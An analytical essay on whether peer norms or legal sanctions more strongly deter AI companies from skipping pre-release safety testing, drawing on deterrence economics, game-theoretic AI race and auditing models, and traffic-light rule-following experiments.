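# Peer Norms and Sanctions as Drivers of Safety Compliance at AI Companies

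## What counts as skipping a safety step, a peer norm and a sanction

Before releasing a new model, companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They also try to provoke it into harmful behaviour, and they add protections where the results worry them. This safety work takes staff and weeks of time, often while a rival is preparing a competing model, and companies sometimes cut it short. Their beliefs about what other AI companies do and approve of might discourage them from doing so, as might the prospect of punishment by an authority.

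Anyone who wants AI companies to do their safety work has to decide whether to focus on peer norms or sanctions. Publicising what careful companies do is fairly cheap and needs no new law, while fines need a statute, inspectors and probably a court. Comparing the two requires clear definitions, because the everyday meanings of "norm", "audit" and "skipping" are so loose that almost any evidence could count for either side.

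### From a trained model to its release

A safety step is work meant to find or reduce danger before a company releases a model. The order of these steps varies between companies, and some overlap with training.

Dangerous-capability tests usually come early. Staff give the model tasks that stand in for something harmful, such as finding an exploitable software flaw, and compare its score with a threshold. Red-teaming is less scripted, with people playing the attacker and looking for any way to get dangerous behaviour out of the model. A company may also give access to an outside evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research. If the results are bad enough, engineers add safeguards. They can train the model further to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model returns, monitor use, and tighten security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model,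 which a thief could copy). Somebody with authority then decides whether the remaining danger is acceptable and signs off if it is. Finally, the company publishes a safety report, often called a "system card", with the tests and their results.

Twelve companies have written parts of this sequence into a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its ideal framework centres on a rule that if a model crosses a danger threshold, the company must bring its safeguards up to a matching level, or pause if it cannot. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. They measure what companies wrote,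 which may differ from what they did, and the standard is demanding for a young industry.

### Forms of skipping

A company skips a safety step when it omits, shortens, postpones or redefines work that its own policy, a public pledge or a law calls for. A company that runs only one week of testing may be reckless, but it has not skipped a step in this sense unless one of those sources called for more.

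| Form | Example | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The framework promises a test of cyberattack skills and nobody runs it | A gap in the safety report, if the company publishes one |
| Less time | Testers get one week where the policy promises four | Very little, unless staff or outside testers speak up |
| Testing another version | Staff test an early version and the company releases a later one | A mismatch, if the report names the version precisely |
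| Late publication | The report comes out weeks after the model | Everything: anyone can compare the two dates |
| Reinterpreting a threshold | Managers decide that a borderline result falls below the limit after all | A change in the public text, but no private rereading of it |

Late reports are easier to count than shortened tests, so any tally that outsiders compile will overrepresent the more visible ways of skipping a safety step. Few people could correct it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes an information gap between the staff who carry out a framework and nearly everyone else, including customers, governments and rival AI companies. Even a company's own board and senior managers may not know whether their staff are following the policy.

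Vague drafting also makes it harder to tell whether a company has skipped a safety step. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to decisions as large as pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later editions without a change log or a stated reason, so an outsider comparing the editions can see the change but has no good way to tell whether it was a sensible correction or a retreat.

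Homewood and colleagues note that Meta and OpenAI have clauses that define acceptable risk partly by reference to what competitors have already deployed, which creates a borderline case. If a rival releases a riskier model and a company uses such a clause to relax its own safeguards, the company has kept to its policy and so, by the definition above, has skipped no safety step. The rival's conduct has still reduced the amount of protection, but a count of broken promises would miss this.

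### Peer norms

Psychologists divide norms into two kinds. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, called what most others do the descriptive norm, and what most others approve or disapprove of the injunctive norm. For an AI developer, the descriptive norm is what it believes its peers actually do before a release, and the injunctive norm is what it believes they think a developer ought to do. (Strictly, a company has no beliefs. What counts is what the people who decide on the release believe.)

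What peers do and what they approve of can push behaviour in opposite directions. Cialdini and colleagues left handbills on car windscreens in a hospital garage and found that 11% of drivers threw them on the ground when the garage was clean, compared with 41% when the researchers had covered the floor in litter. The gap widened to 6% against 54% when a passer-by had just dropped a handbill, drawing the drivers' attention to the floor. Disapproval of littering was as widespread in the dirty garage as in the clean one. A developer could likewise know that its peers condemn rushed testing and still rush because it sees them rushing. Dropping a handbill is a much smaller matter than delaying a product, so the experiment is far more useful for illustrating the distinction than for estimating the size of any effect at a company.

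The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a stricter account in "The Rules We Live By", the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). It concerns situations in which each member of a population gains by breaking a rule, although all do better if all keep it. The rule is a social norm in that population if a large enough part of the population knows that it exists and applies, and prefers to follow it provided they believe both that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people must also believe that the others might punish a breach. For other people, the normative expectation is enough because they find it reasonable.

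Let R be "run the full dangerous-capability tests before release" and let P be the leading AI companies. The empirical expectation then corresponds to the descriptive norm, and the normative expectation roughly to the injunctive one. The key phrase is "on condition". Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not anyone else does, so tooth-brushing is a habit rather than a norm. Similarly, a company that would run the full tests even if every rival had stopped acts on its own convictions, so its conduct is not evidence for peer norms. A company that runs them only while it believes enough others do shows conditional compliance.

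A norm can therefore exist without anybody obeying it. Every company might be willing to run the full tests if the others did, but believe that the others do not.

That belief could be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of a survey in which every landlord said they would rent to an unmarried couple, yet on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would. This is called pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately hold the same view but each thinks the others hold a different one. AI companies could easily make such mistakes about each other, since most testing is private and a rival sees mainly a launch date and a report. A company that launches quickly may seem to have cut its testing short when it actually started testing earlier. Bicchieri hypothesizes that when conduct is private, a norm may outlive people's adherence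 to it because nobody observes the breaches, and then decay very quickly once the extent of the breaches becomes public.

A peer norm among AI developers is therefore what each developer believes peers do (the descriptive norm) and approve of (the injunctive norm). Even excellent data on what companies do can be a poor measure of these beliefs.

### Sanctions and audits

A sanction is a cost that an authority imposes for a breach, such as a fine or an order to withdraw a model. The economic theory behind it is blunt. A person commits an offence, according to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. What deters is the expected penalty, which is the probability of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the penalty:

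expected penalty = p × F

*The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) multiplies a $1,000 fine by a one-in-ten chance of conviction to get an expected penalty of $100. At the same odds, the expected penalty for a violation of SB-53, California's law on frontier AI, would be $100,000 if the maximum of $1 million were imposed. Stigler called this calculation a first approximation, and it leaves out how people feel about risk.

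An audit is an outside check on whether a company did a step. It raises p but doesn't change F, so it is not itself a penalty. Homewood and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for checks against legal duties and call checks against a company's self-imposed standards "reviews". Both raise the chance of detection, so "audit" can cover both when comparing them with norms. Their distinction between compliance and adequacy is more useful, because a company can pass a check on whether it followed its framework even if the framework was too weak. Separating detection from punishment also has practical value because their effects may differ. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe a change in the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than a change in the punishment does.

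Audits also complicate the comparison between peer norms and sanctions because they affect both. When auditors publicly report that a company ran its tests in full, the regulator learns that there is nothing to punish, and every rival learns that another company is following the rule. If compliance rises after audits begin, the threat of punishment may explain only part of the increase.

A peer sanction is a penalty that competitors or colleagues impose, such as public criticism by researchers at other laboratories or exclusion from joint work. It belongs with peer norms because some people follow a norm only when it is enforced, although it may feel much like a fine to the manager who receives it. Peer norms and sanctions can also interfere with each other. Attaching a fine or a payment to a behaviour can weaken the norm or moral motive behind it, an effect called crowding out. For example,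 managers who used to run a test because responsible developers run it may come to see the fine as the price of skipping it.

### One company, three explanations

A hypothetical developer, Northlake, promises in its framework to test for biological-weapons capability for four weeks. A rival launches a comparable model, apparently after about a week of such tests, and Northlake cuts its own testing to one week. The cut may have any of three explanations, though from outside it looks like the effect of a norm.

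Northlake's managers may have accepted losing four weeks because they thought all serious developers did the same and expected it of one another. The rival's launch persuaded them that this was no longer true, which is a norm effect.

Or they may have inferred that the other three weeks probably find nothing, because the rival has good scientists who were content with a week. Both Cialdini and colleagues and Bicchieri would class this as a descriptive norm, since on their accounts other people's behaviour influences us partly as evidence of what works. For AI companies it is better to keep the inference separate from the norm. A published study showing that the later weeks catch real hazards would correct the inference but would not change the norm.

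Or the managers may have feared losing sales by being slower than a rival. This is competitive pressure, and it can make one company copy another even if its managers have no view about what is normal or right.

Research on business imitation already covers the last two motives. Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why do firms imitate each other?*, divided theories of imitation into those in which firms follow others they think are better informed and those in which firms copy to keep level with competitors. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?*, a study of new products in the Japanese soft-drink industry, found support for both, so the motives can coexist in one market.

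Changing one fact at a time would distinguish Northlake's possible motives. If the managers learned that the rival had tested for four weeks, they should restore the longer test if a norm or an inference drove the cut, but not if sales did, because the rival's model would still be on the market. If the rival had tested for only one week but the managers had solid proof that the later weeks find dangers, they could no longer infer that those weeks are unnecessary, though a manager who complies only when others do might still refuse to run the longer test alone. If the rival sold only to customers Northlake does not serve, the commercial motive would disappear and the other two would remain. Outsiders can seldom run any of these experiments on a real company, and real managers may well hold all three motives at once.

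The effect of a fine also would not show why Northlake cut the four weeks, because a large enough expected penalty could make the company restore them whatever its motive for cutting them.

### What "more strongly" could mean

The claim that peer norms affect skipping more strongly than sanctions do, or the reverse, can mean at least three things, and whether it is true of a given industry can depend on which one is meant.

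The "stronger" driver could mean the one that changes behaviour more per unit of policy effort, which is what a government with a limited budget wants to know. This effort is hard to compare across measures. An information campaign about rivals' testing and a new inspectorate both cost money, but the inspectorate also takes legislation and years of waiting, and there is no obvious way to weigh these against each other. A compliance game, an experiment in which participants gain money by breaking a rule or taking an unsafe option, can partly avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the price of each measure.

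On another reading, the question is which driver explains more of the observed behaviour, and the answer depends on how much each driver has varied. In a country with no penalties for skipping, for example, six of ten developers might shorten their tests when they come to believe that shortened tests are now normal. Beliefs about peers would explain much of the difference between these six and the other four, but sanctions would explain none of it, since all ten faced the same lack of penalties. If parliament then introduced a heavy fine and all six went back to full testing, sanctions would look very powerful on the first reading, but they would still explain none of the original behaviour.

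The remaining reading is durability under competition, meaning which driver still works when skipping a safety step becomes more profitable. Suppose a three-week delay would cost Northlake $20 million in sales. An expected penalty of $100,000 would not deter it, and an effective penalty would have to grow with the sales at stake. A norm can hold even when skipping is very profitable if managers think enough of their rivals are also resisting the temptation, but it can fail over a small gain if they stop thinking so.

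## How peer norms and sanctions each change the decision

In the simplest account, Becker's rule, a company skips a safety step if its gain from skipping, G, is larger than the expected penalty, p × F. Rivals affect the decision only if they change G.

Two extra terms bring the rivals in. One is a norm cost. Managers who skip a test that everyone else runs may feel ashamed or lose standing with researchers they hope to hire, and they will probably mind this more if they believe that most of their rivals comply. The other is a competitive loss, the sales a company gives up by complying while others skip. Suppose a company has N rivals and believes that k of them comply. If it skips, it bears a norm cost of a for each of those k rivals. If it complies, it loses c to each of the others. It then complies if

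a × k + pF ≥ G + c × (N − k)

The left side adds up what skipping would cost the company, and the right side what complying would cost it.

### An invented example with five companies

Take an industry of five identical companies. All the numbers here are invented, and could stand for millions of dollars. Each company gains 40 by skipping. If it complies, it loses 10 for every rival that skips, and if it skips, it bears a norm cost of 15 for every rival that complies. Writing P for the expected penalty, a company with k complying rivals complies if

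15k + P ≥ 40 + 10(4 − k)

which simplifies to 25k + P ≥ 80. One more complying rival therefore does the same work as an extra 25 of expected penalty. Of this, 15 comes from the norm and 10 from the relief of having one less fast competitor.

| Expected penalty P | Complying rivals a company needs | Skipping rivals it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 35 | 2 | 2 |
| 55 | 1 | 3 |
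| 80 | 0 | 4 |

With no penalty, full compliance can last, because a company with four complying rivals would face a norm cost of 60 for skipping and gain only 40. But if one company runs short of cash and skips, the other four each have only three complying rivals. For each of them, the norm cost of skipping falls to 45 and the gain rises to 50, so they skip too, and no company complies.

An expected penalty of 5 would have been enough to prevent the collapse by keeping the other four companies compliant. Once every company is skipping, the norm cost is zero and competitive pressure is at its highest, so a fine alone has to reach an expected 80, sixteen times as much, before any company will comply on its own.

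Companies can also return to compliance together. If P is 35 and three of them agree to comply, each has two complying rivals and keeps its word (65 against 60). The remaining two then see three companies complying and join them. With no penalty, all five would have to start complying at the same time. A modest fine can therefore make a joint pledge workable even where the fine alone would change nothing.

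Which driver is stronger therefore depends on how many companies comply at the start. A campaign that doubles the norm cost to 30 per complying rival would achieve nothing in an industry where everyone skips, because no company has a complying rival. If everyone complies at the start, the same campaign would keep each company complying even if two of its rivals skipped, as would an expected penalty of 30.

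Competitive pressure alone can make skipping spread. If we remove the norm cost from the example and set P at 50, a company still complies if one rival skips, but not if two do. So when real companies shorten their tests one after another, that does not prove that a norm had ever kept them complying.

Real companies differ. A company that gains only 20 by skipping would keep complying after one other company defected, even without a fine, and a few such companies could stop a collapse partway. The straight-line norm cost is also an assumption, and there are reasons to doubt it.

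### Audits and larger fines

In Becker's arithmetic, a one-in-ten chance of paying 100 and a one-in-two chance of paying 20 both give an expected penalty of 10. A government might conclude that it can save on inspectors by raising the fine, since detection is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker used estimates that the United States in 1965 spent about $500 on police and courts per reported offence, and $2,000 per arrest, for seven major felonies. *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* (Fleury 2019) presents Becker's analysis as showing that a society should choose the probability and the punishment together, and accept that the best achievable amount of crime is above zero.

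The chance of detection and the size of the fine are not interchangeable, partly because the law usually caps the fine. SB-53 allows at most $1 million, so even certain detection could not deter the hypothetical Northlake from breaking the law to avoid a delay that would cost it $20 million. At a detection rate of one in ten, only a fine above $200 million would deter it. An industry where the fine is already large but nobody is ever caught needs inspectors rather than a larger fine.

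The effect of a sanction also depends on the company's attitude to risk. A rare, enormous fine should deter a risk-averse company more than frequent small fines with the same expected value. A risk-seeking company responds more to the likelihood of a fine than to its size, which is how the judges in Becker's account thought offenders behave.

Another difference follows from Becker's formula for police "activity", which he approximates as the number of offences that end in conviction, or p multiplied by the number of offences. Suppose a regulator has enough staff to prove one breach a year and the fine is 50. A company that skips alone is sure to be caught, so its expected penalty is 50. If all five companies skip, each has a one-in-five chance of being caught and an expected penalty of 10. The expected penalty therefore falls as more rivals skip, unless the regulator's budget grows with the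 number of breaches. Hiring more inspectors could remove this dependence on rivals, but raising the fine would not.

Finally, companies can learn from a published audit whether their rivals comply. In the example with no penalty, suppose all five comply but each wrongly believes that one rival has skipped. They would all start skipping. An audit that showed full compliance would prevent this without anyone paying a fine, while a larger fine with no audit would leave the false belief in place. But an audit can also reduce compliance. If it revealed that two companies were skipping, the other three would learn that they had been complying on a mistaken assumption.

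### How a fine can weaken or strengthen a norm

So far the fine has added to the norm cost without changing it. Suppose instead that a fine with P = 10 crowds out part of the norm, and the norm cost falls from 15 to 5 per complying rival. A company whose four rivals all comply would now lose 5 × 4 + 10 = 30 by skipping and gain 40, so it skips, and so does every other company. Full compliance was stable without the fine, when the norm cost of skipping was 15 × 4 = 60, but the small fine makes it unstable.

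The expected penalty would have to reach 20 to make full compliance possible again, and even then a single defection would end it. If all five companies were already skipping, losing the norm would change nothing, because it has no force without complying rivals. Crowding out is therefore most dangerous where compliance is high and the planned fine is small. The standard real-life example is a group of day-care centres that fined parents for collecting their children late, after which more parents came late.

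Why would a fine weaken a norm at all? Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, offer an answer based on what an action reveals about the person who takes it. In their model a large number of people each decide whether to do something that helps others. Leaving out some refinements, a person does it if

v × e + y − c + μ × D ≥ 0

Here v is how much the person cares about others, e is the benefit to others, y is the legal incentive and c is the cost of acting. D is the difference between observers' opinion of those who act and of those who don't, and μ is how much people care about that opinion. The last term, μD, is the norm. Observers can't see v directly, so they infer it from behaviour.

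Social pressure to comply, D, is weakest when complying and skipping are both common, because neither choice then reveals much about a company. The pressure is stronger when almost nobody complies, because a company that does looks unusually conscientious and earns honour. It is also stronger when almost everybody complies, because a company that skips looks unusually bad and suffers stigma. This result holds when most people have middling values of v and few have extreme ones.

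In the five-company example, pressure from the norm rose steadily with each rival that complied. On Bénabou and Tirole's account, that pressure would be weakest when about half of companies comply, so a fine could weaken or strengthen the norm depending on how many already do. A fine that raises compliance from very rare to about half makes complying less honourable, which crowds out part of the norm. If the fine instead raises compliance from half to nearly all, skipping carries more stigma and the norm grows stronger. This version of the model does not include full crowding out, where the incentive does more harm than good, but the invented example shows what that would look like.

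A law may also affect behaviour by giving people new information, which legal scholars call the expressive function of law. Bénabou and Tirole assume that the government knows things citizens don't, such as how many people evade tax or how much damage a pollutant does, and that citizens try to work these out from the penalties it sets.

The right penalty then depends on what people are unsure about. If they are unsure how willing others are to comply, a harsh penalty suggests that the government has found widespread cheating, so a government that knows compliance to be high should set a milder penalty than it otherwise would. If people are unsure how harmful the behaviour is, a harsh penalty suggests that it is very harmful, so the government should set a harsher one than it otherwise would. These adjustments make sense only when penalties are costly to impose. If they cost nothing, the government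 could get the compliance it wanted by setting the right penalty and would have no reason to adjust it for what people might infer.

Crowding out lowers the norm cost per rival, but the bad-news effect can undo compliance by lowering k instead. In the five-company example, suppose a new fine with P = 10 leads managers to believe that only two of their four rivals comply, when they had thought all four did. They now compare 2 × 15 + 10 = 40 with 60 and skip.

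There is some evidence that laws and penalties change beliefs about other people. Bénabou and Tirole cite research on the British COVID-19 lockdown, after which many more survey respondents believed that most people approved of social distancing. The fall in movement was more closely linked to this change in belief than to the rules, which were weakly enforced. They also cite a two-player experiment by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele in which both players did well only if both worked hard. Penalties for slacking raised effort when the experimenters imposed them automatically. When a third party who had seen the previous round chose to impose them, players who had worked hard concluded that their partner had not, and worked less.

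For AI companies, the mechanism works only if the government knows something the companies don't. It seems unlikely to know more about the dangers of a new model than the developer, which has usually studied the model for longer than any official. It could more plausibly know more about rivals' compliance, because a regulator that receives confidential reports from every company would see what each hides from the others. The regulator could also publish the compliance figures, but Bénabou and Tirole point out that this has a credibility problem, because a government that wants more compliance has a motive to announce good figures and keep quiet about bad ones.

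### A model of an AI race

Researchers have also built formal models of AI development. These models show what follows from a set of assumptions, and none is based on observations of AI companies. They also contain no norm cost like the one in the five-company example. When players in them imitate each other, they copy whoever earned more. The models are therefore quite informative about sanctions, agreements and competitive pressure, but they cannot be used to measure how much approval or disrepute among peers adds.

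*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing through a number of rounds towards a large prize. A safe developer pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s. If both arrive together, they share the prize. If the winner was unsafe, then with probability r a disaster wipes out everything it earned.

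The paper's own settings make the conflict easy to see. The prize is 10,000, a safe race takes 100 rounds on average, and an unsafe developer is one and a half times as fast. Take a disaster risk of 60%. Ignoring small amounts for costs and income along the way, each developer earns roughly this much per round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

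Two safe developers share 100 per round. An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which is worth 150 per round, but it keeps the money in only 40% of cases, so it averages 60. Skipping safety pays better whatever the rival does, but both developers would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe.

The result depends on the risk, r. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if r is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% at this speed. But developers in the model copy successful players, which leads the population to safety only if r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. The range between 33% and 78% is the paper's "dilemma zone", where safety is better for both developers but unsafe behaviour spreads. Above 78%, safety spreads without intervention, while below 33%, risk-taking is the better outcome for everyone in the model.

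The race can also have two stable outcomes. At a risk of 70%, a developer facing a safe rival earns 50 by being safe and 45 by being unsafe, so two safe developers would have no reason to change. A developer facing an unsafe rival earns almost nothing by being safe and about 22 by being unsafe, so two unsafe developers would have no reason to change either. This is the same kind of tipping as in the five-company example, and here competitive pressure alone produces it.

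### Punishing everyone or only those who promised

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) presents an earlier version of the model, in which safe developers can punish unsafe ones by slowing them down. In practice, this might mean reporting misconduct to the press or the authorities, or refusing to collaborate. Punishment could make developers act safely in the dilemma zone, but it could also cause over-regulation by suppressing risk-taking where the risk was low. Rewarding safe developers, for example by sharing knowledge or staff with them, avoided this drawback in several of the scenarios examined.

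A regulator could avoid over-regulation by punishing only in the dilemma zone, but it would have to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance, which is hard with a new technology. The later paper examines whether a rule can work without this knowledge. Before the race, each developer may offer to commit to safety, and the agreement holds only if both accept. A developer can be punished for cheating after it signs, but not for refusing to sign.

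Developers have a reason to sign a safety commitment when others use a strategy of conditional compliance with a penalty, which means playing safe with a partner who has also signed, punishing a partner who cheats, and playing unsafe against anyone who refuses to sign. At a 60% risk, two developers using this strategy earn 50 each. A developer that refuses to sign earns 30, because its rival also plays unsafe and it loses the chance to race against someone slower. In the simulations, this strategy takes over the lower part of the dilemma zone. When the risk is low, developers that refuse to sign and take risks dominate, which is the desirable outcome in the model.

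Punishment has to be effective enough to leave the cheat slower than the punisher. In one setting, it takes 1 off the cheat's speed and 0.3 off the punisher's, so the cheat drops from 1.5 to 0.5 while the punisher drops from 1 to 0.7. If punishing also slows the punisher by 1, the punisher stops and the cheat still wins, which helps explain why some cheats survive in that setting. Han and colleagues found much the same pattern when an outside institution did the punishing, except that a weaker penalty improved safety less in the dilemma zone.

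The model supports pledges backed by penalties, but it gives no reason to expect much from a pledge that nobody enforces. It also assumes that partners can tell whether a signatory cheated, which is a large assumption for AI companies because most safety testing happens in private.

I would not put much weight on its warning about over-regulation, either, because of how the model measures welfare.

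In the model, the unsafe winner loses its own earnings in a disaster, nobody else is harmed, and welfare is the developers' combined income. This is why skipping safety precautions can count as desirable even in a race with a 30% chance of disaster. If a disaster would also harm the public, safety is worth enforcing at much lower levels of risk.

### Who pays the auditors

In Han's race, punishers can see who cheated. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) adds auditors to detect cheating, and each AI company must work with one. A good auditor detects unsafe behaviour 60% of the time but makes a net loss of 1, because its tools and staff are expensive. A poor auditor detects nothing and breaks even. Companies can tell which kind they have, but the government cannot, so paying every auditor the same amount would give none of them a reason to improve.

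In the model, paying auditors a bounty for every unsafe company they catch fails completely. Companies behave well when they face a good auditor, so the auditor catches nobody, earns no bounty and still bears its loss of 1. Auditors learn to stop investing, and companies go back to skipping. The bounty rewards detection, but most of a good auditor's value lies in preventing breaches.

The alternative is to pay every auditor in advance and take the money back if the government later discovers a breach that the auditor missed. The payment has to exceed 1, the gap in profit between good and poor auditors. With a payment of 1.2, a good auditor whose clients behave well ends up with 0.2, while a poor auditor misses its clients' breaches and loses the payment. Good auditors then become common in the dilemma zone, though some still grow complacent and let unsafe behaviour return.

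The subsidy comes from the government because Bova expects companies to pay more to auditors who are likely to judge them favourably. If customers rewarded companies for having a strict auditor, it might be unnecessary. Either way, the government needs its own means of discovering breaches that auditors miss, so it cannot leave all the monitoring to them.

This model also separates detection from punishment, which is a slowdown imposed on the companies that auditors catch. A mild slowdown is enough to deter companies if the detection rate is high, but it must be more severe as the rate falls. Bova doubts that a government could shut a powerful company out of the market altogether, which limits how far severity can make up for weak detection.

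Over-regulation is a concern here too, and welfare is again measured narrowly. In one illustration, language models carry a disaster risk of around 50%, and skipping safety precautions gives a fourfold speed advantage. Auditing would mostly over-regulate under those assumptions, though few members of the public would accept such a risk. When Bova adds harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefit of having the technology early, over-regulation stops being an important concern.

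### Rules for developers and for their customers

A sanction can also target the wrong company. A government might prefer to regulate the hospitals, law firms and banks that adapt general-purpose models for their own use, because they are closest to the people at risk. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could reduce the total amount of safety work.

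The model has one developer and one specialist firm that adapts the developer's model. The developer invests first in performance and safety, the specialist adds to both, and they share the revenue. Each pays for its own work, and its costs rise with the square of its effort. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either or both, and penalties for missing it are assumed to be strict.

In the simplest case, with equal costs and revenue split in half, the developer and the specialist each invest 0.25 in safety when there is no rule, for a total of 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4, the developer can cut its safety work to zero because the specialist must make up the difference. Total safety then falls to 0.4. The developer's return from safety, after its costs, rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, while the specialist's drops from 0.1875 to 0.04. Solving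 the game shows that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect.

A stricter rule on both sides works much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, total safety doubles and each side's return rises to 0.25. Both sides would have liked to invest more, but neither could trust the other to do the same. The penalty makes their promises credible, much as it does for the developers who sign an agreement in Han's race.

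Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring. In the paper's model, one developer sells several competing firms access to its AI. Safety investment means collecting more training data, which makes accidents rarer, and accidents cost the firms money. A minimum safety level for either the developer or the firms never lowers total safety investment, and raises it if the minimum is high enough. Larger fines for accidents also raise it. Both measures reduce profits, and a very strict minimum could drive the developer out of the market.

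Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and leaving out competition and bargaining between the firms. The timing of the bargaining probably matters. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests first and then negotiates its fee, so it can charge more for a model that saves its customers safety work. Laufer and colleagues fix the revenue shares before anyone invests, so the developer can leave the safety work to the specialist without accepting a lower share. Which paper is closer to the truth depends on whether AI companies' customers pay more for safer models, and neither paper tests this.

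Tsoy's result on audits assumes perfect enforcement. The regulator always detects a shortfall (Becker's p is 1), and the fine, F, is always large enough to deter one. The model therefore assumes that an audited developer meets the minimum, and it derives how the firms downstream respond. As long as those firms still do safety work of their own, they cut it by exactly as much as the developer's extra work is worth to them, and total safety stays the same. Auditing the developer raises the total only if the minimum is so high that the downstream firms do no safety work of their own.

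Competition also has a different effect in Tsoy's model than in the AI race. Downstream firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. This result depends on accidents being expensive for the firm that causes them, as when a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. The model excludes catastrophic risks. A test for biological-weapons capability, for example, mostly protects people who are not the company's customers, so the company has much less commercial reason to run it.

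## What experiments on rule-following have found

The models of AI races include no norm cost, so they can't show how much people care about what their peers do. Experiments can measure this by letting people earn money if they break a rule. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports the most useful experiments for comparing peer norms with sanctions. They varied both penalties and beliefs about other people within a single task, and had 14,034 participants.

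### A costly rule with no purpose

Each participant starts with 20 money units, worth one dollar in total, and loses one unit per second until a circle on the screen crosses a finish line. A red traffic light along the way turns green after 12 seconds. Participants know that they earn the most by moving fast and that the rule is to wait for green. They can click through the red light at any time, which harms nobody and carries no penalty. They act alone and anonymously. Waiting costs them about half of what they could have earned.

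Seventy percent of participants waited at the light. Becker's rule predicts that none would, because jumping it brings a gain and the expected penalty is zero. Among participants who first had to answer questions about what each choice would pay, 58% waited, so some of the 70% had probably not thought about the money. In an abstract version, with a disappearing cross instead of a traffic light, 60% waited, so it is unlikely that people were only acting out a driving habit.

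None of these people had a material reason to obey, but they may still have cared what others did or expected of them. To measure this, Gächter and colleagues asked new participants whether they would wait if 0–20% of others did, if 21–40% did, and so on up to 81–100%. About 20% would wait in every case and 34% in none. Another 31% would wait only if enough others did, which is conditional compliance. The remaining 15% showed no consistent trend.

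On average, 29% would wait at the red light if hardly anyone else did, and 56% would if nearly everyone did. A separate group considered how many others disapproved of jumping the light, and its compliance rose from 35% to 56% as that number grew. Others' behavior therefore seemed to matter slightly more than their approval, but with about 160 people in each group, the difference may be due to chance.

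The people who wait regardless of others are harder to explain. Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025) suggest in *Norms as obligations* that a rule can stop people from weighing up the choice at all. In their experiment, one participant chose how to divide money with another, without at first knowing what the other would get but with an easy way to find out. When the experimenters stated a norm about which option to choose, most participants followed it, even if it cost them money, and fewer looked up the effect on the other person. Such obedience would keep a safety test running at a company whose rivals had dropped it, but it might also discourage staff from asking whether the test was any good.

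### Bad examples and good examples

If many people comply only when others do, good examples should raise compliance and bad ones should lower it. There is much better evidence that bad examples lower compliance than that good ones raise it.

Gächter and colleagues had participants repeat the traffic-light task while up to six other circles replayed the moves of earlier participants. Among people who saw no other circles, 77% waited. This is higher than 58% partly because many of them had not answered the questions about pay and compliance rose when people repeated the task. A single violator lowered compliance by about eight points in every group of two or more peers, even when the other five peers in a group of six waited. When all six peers jumped, 55% of participants still waited. When every peer waited, compliance rose so little that the change could be due to chance.

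When participants then did the task a third time, alone, those who had seen more violations were more likely to break the rule. The researchers estimate that seeing only violators, rather than none, raised later rule-breaking by about 12 percentage points.

Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023) found the same asymmetry in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, a preregistered set of experiments with 3,226 participants. Compliance was 58% among participants who saw no peer, 47% among those who saw a single peer jump the light at once, and 39% among those whose peer waited nine seconds before jumping it. It was 64% among those whose peer waited for green, but with about 200 people in each group, this is not a reliable increase. Separate participants, asked to guess how others would behave, expected compliance to be seven or eight percentage points lower after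 a bad example but no higher after a good one.

One reason good examples do so little is that people already expected a fair amount of compliance, so the norm was already having most of its effect. In the work by Gächter and colleagues, the median guess was that 60% of people waited, close to the true figure. Even participants who imagined that more than 80% of others waited did so themselves only 56% of the time, about the same as people who had no information.

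Another reason is that some people seem to be looking for an excuse. Molleman and colleagues tested this by adding a yellow light. In some groups the light turned from red to yellow after nine seconds and to green after twelve. The rule was still to wait for green, and moving at nine seconds paid the same as before, but compliance fell from 58% to 39%. Nearly all the extra violators moved on yellow. Adding a peer who also moved on yellow made almost no further difference. It looks as though the same people took whichever excuse came first, because the effects of ambiguity and a bad example should have added up if they had worked on different people.

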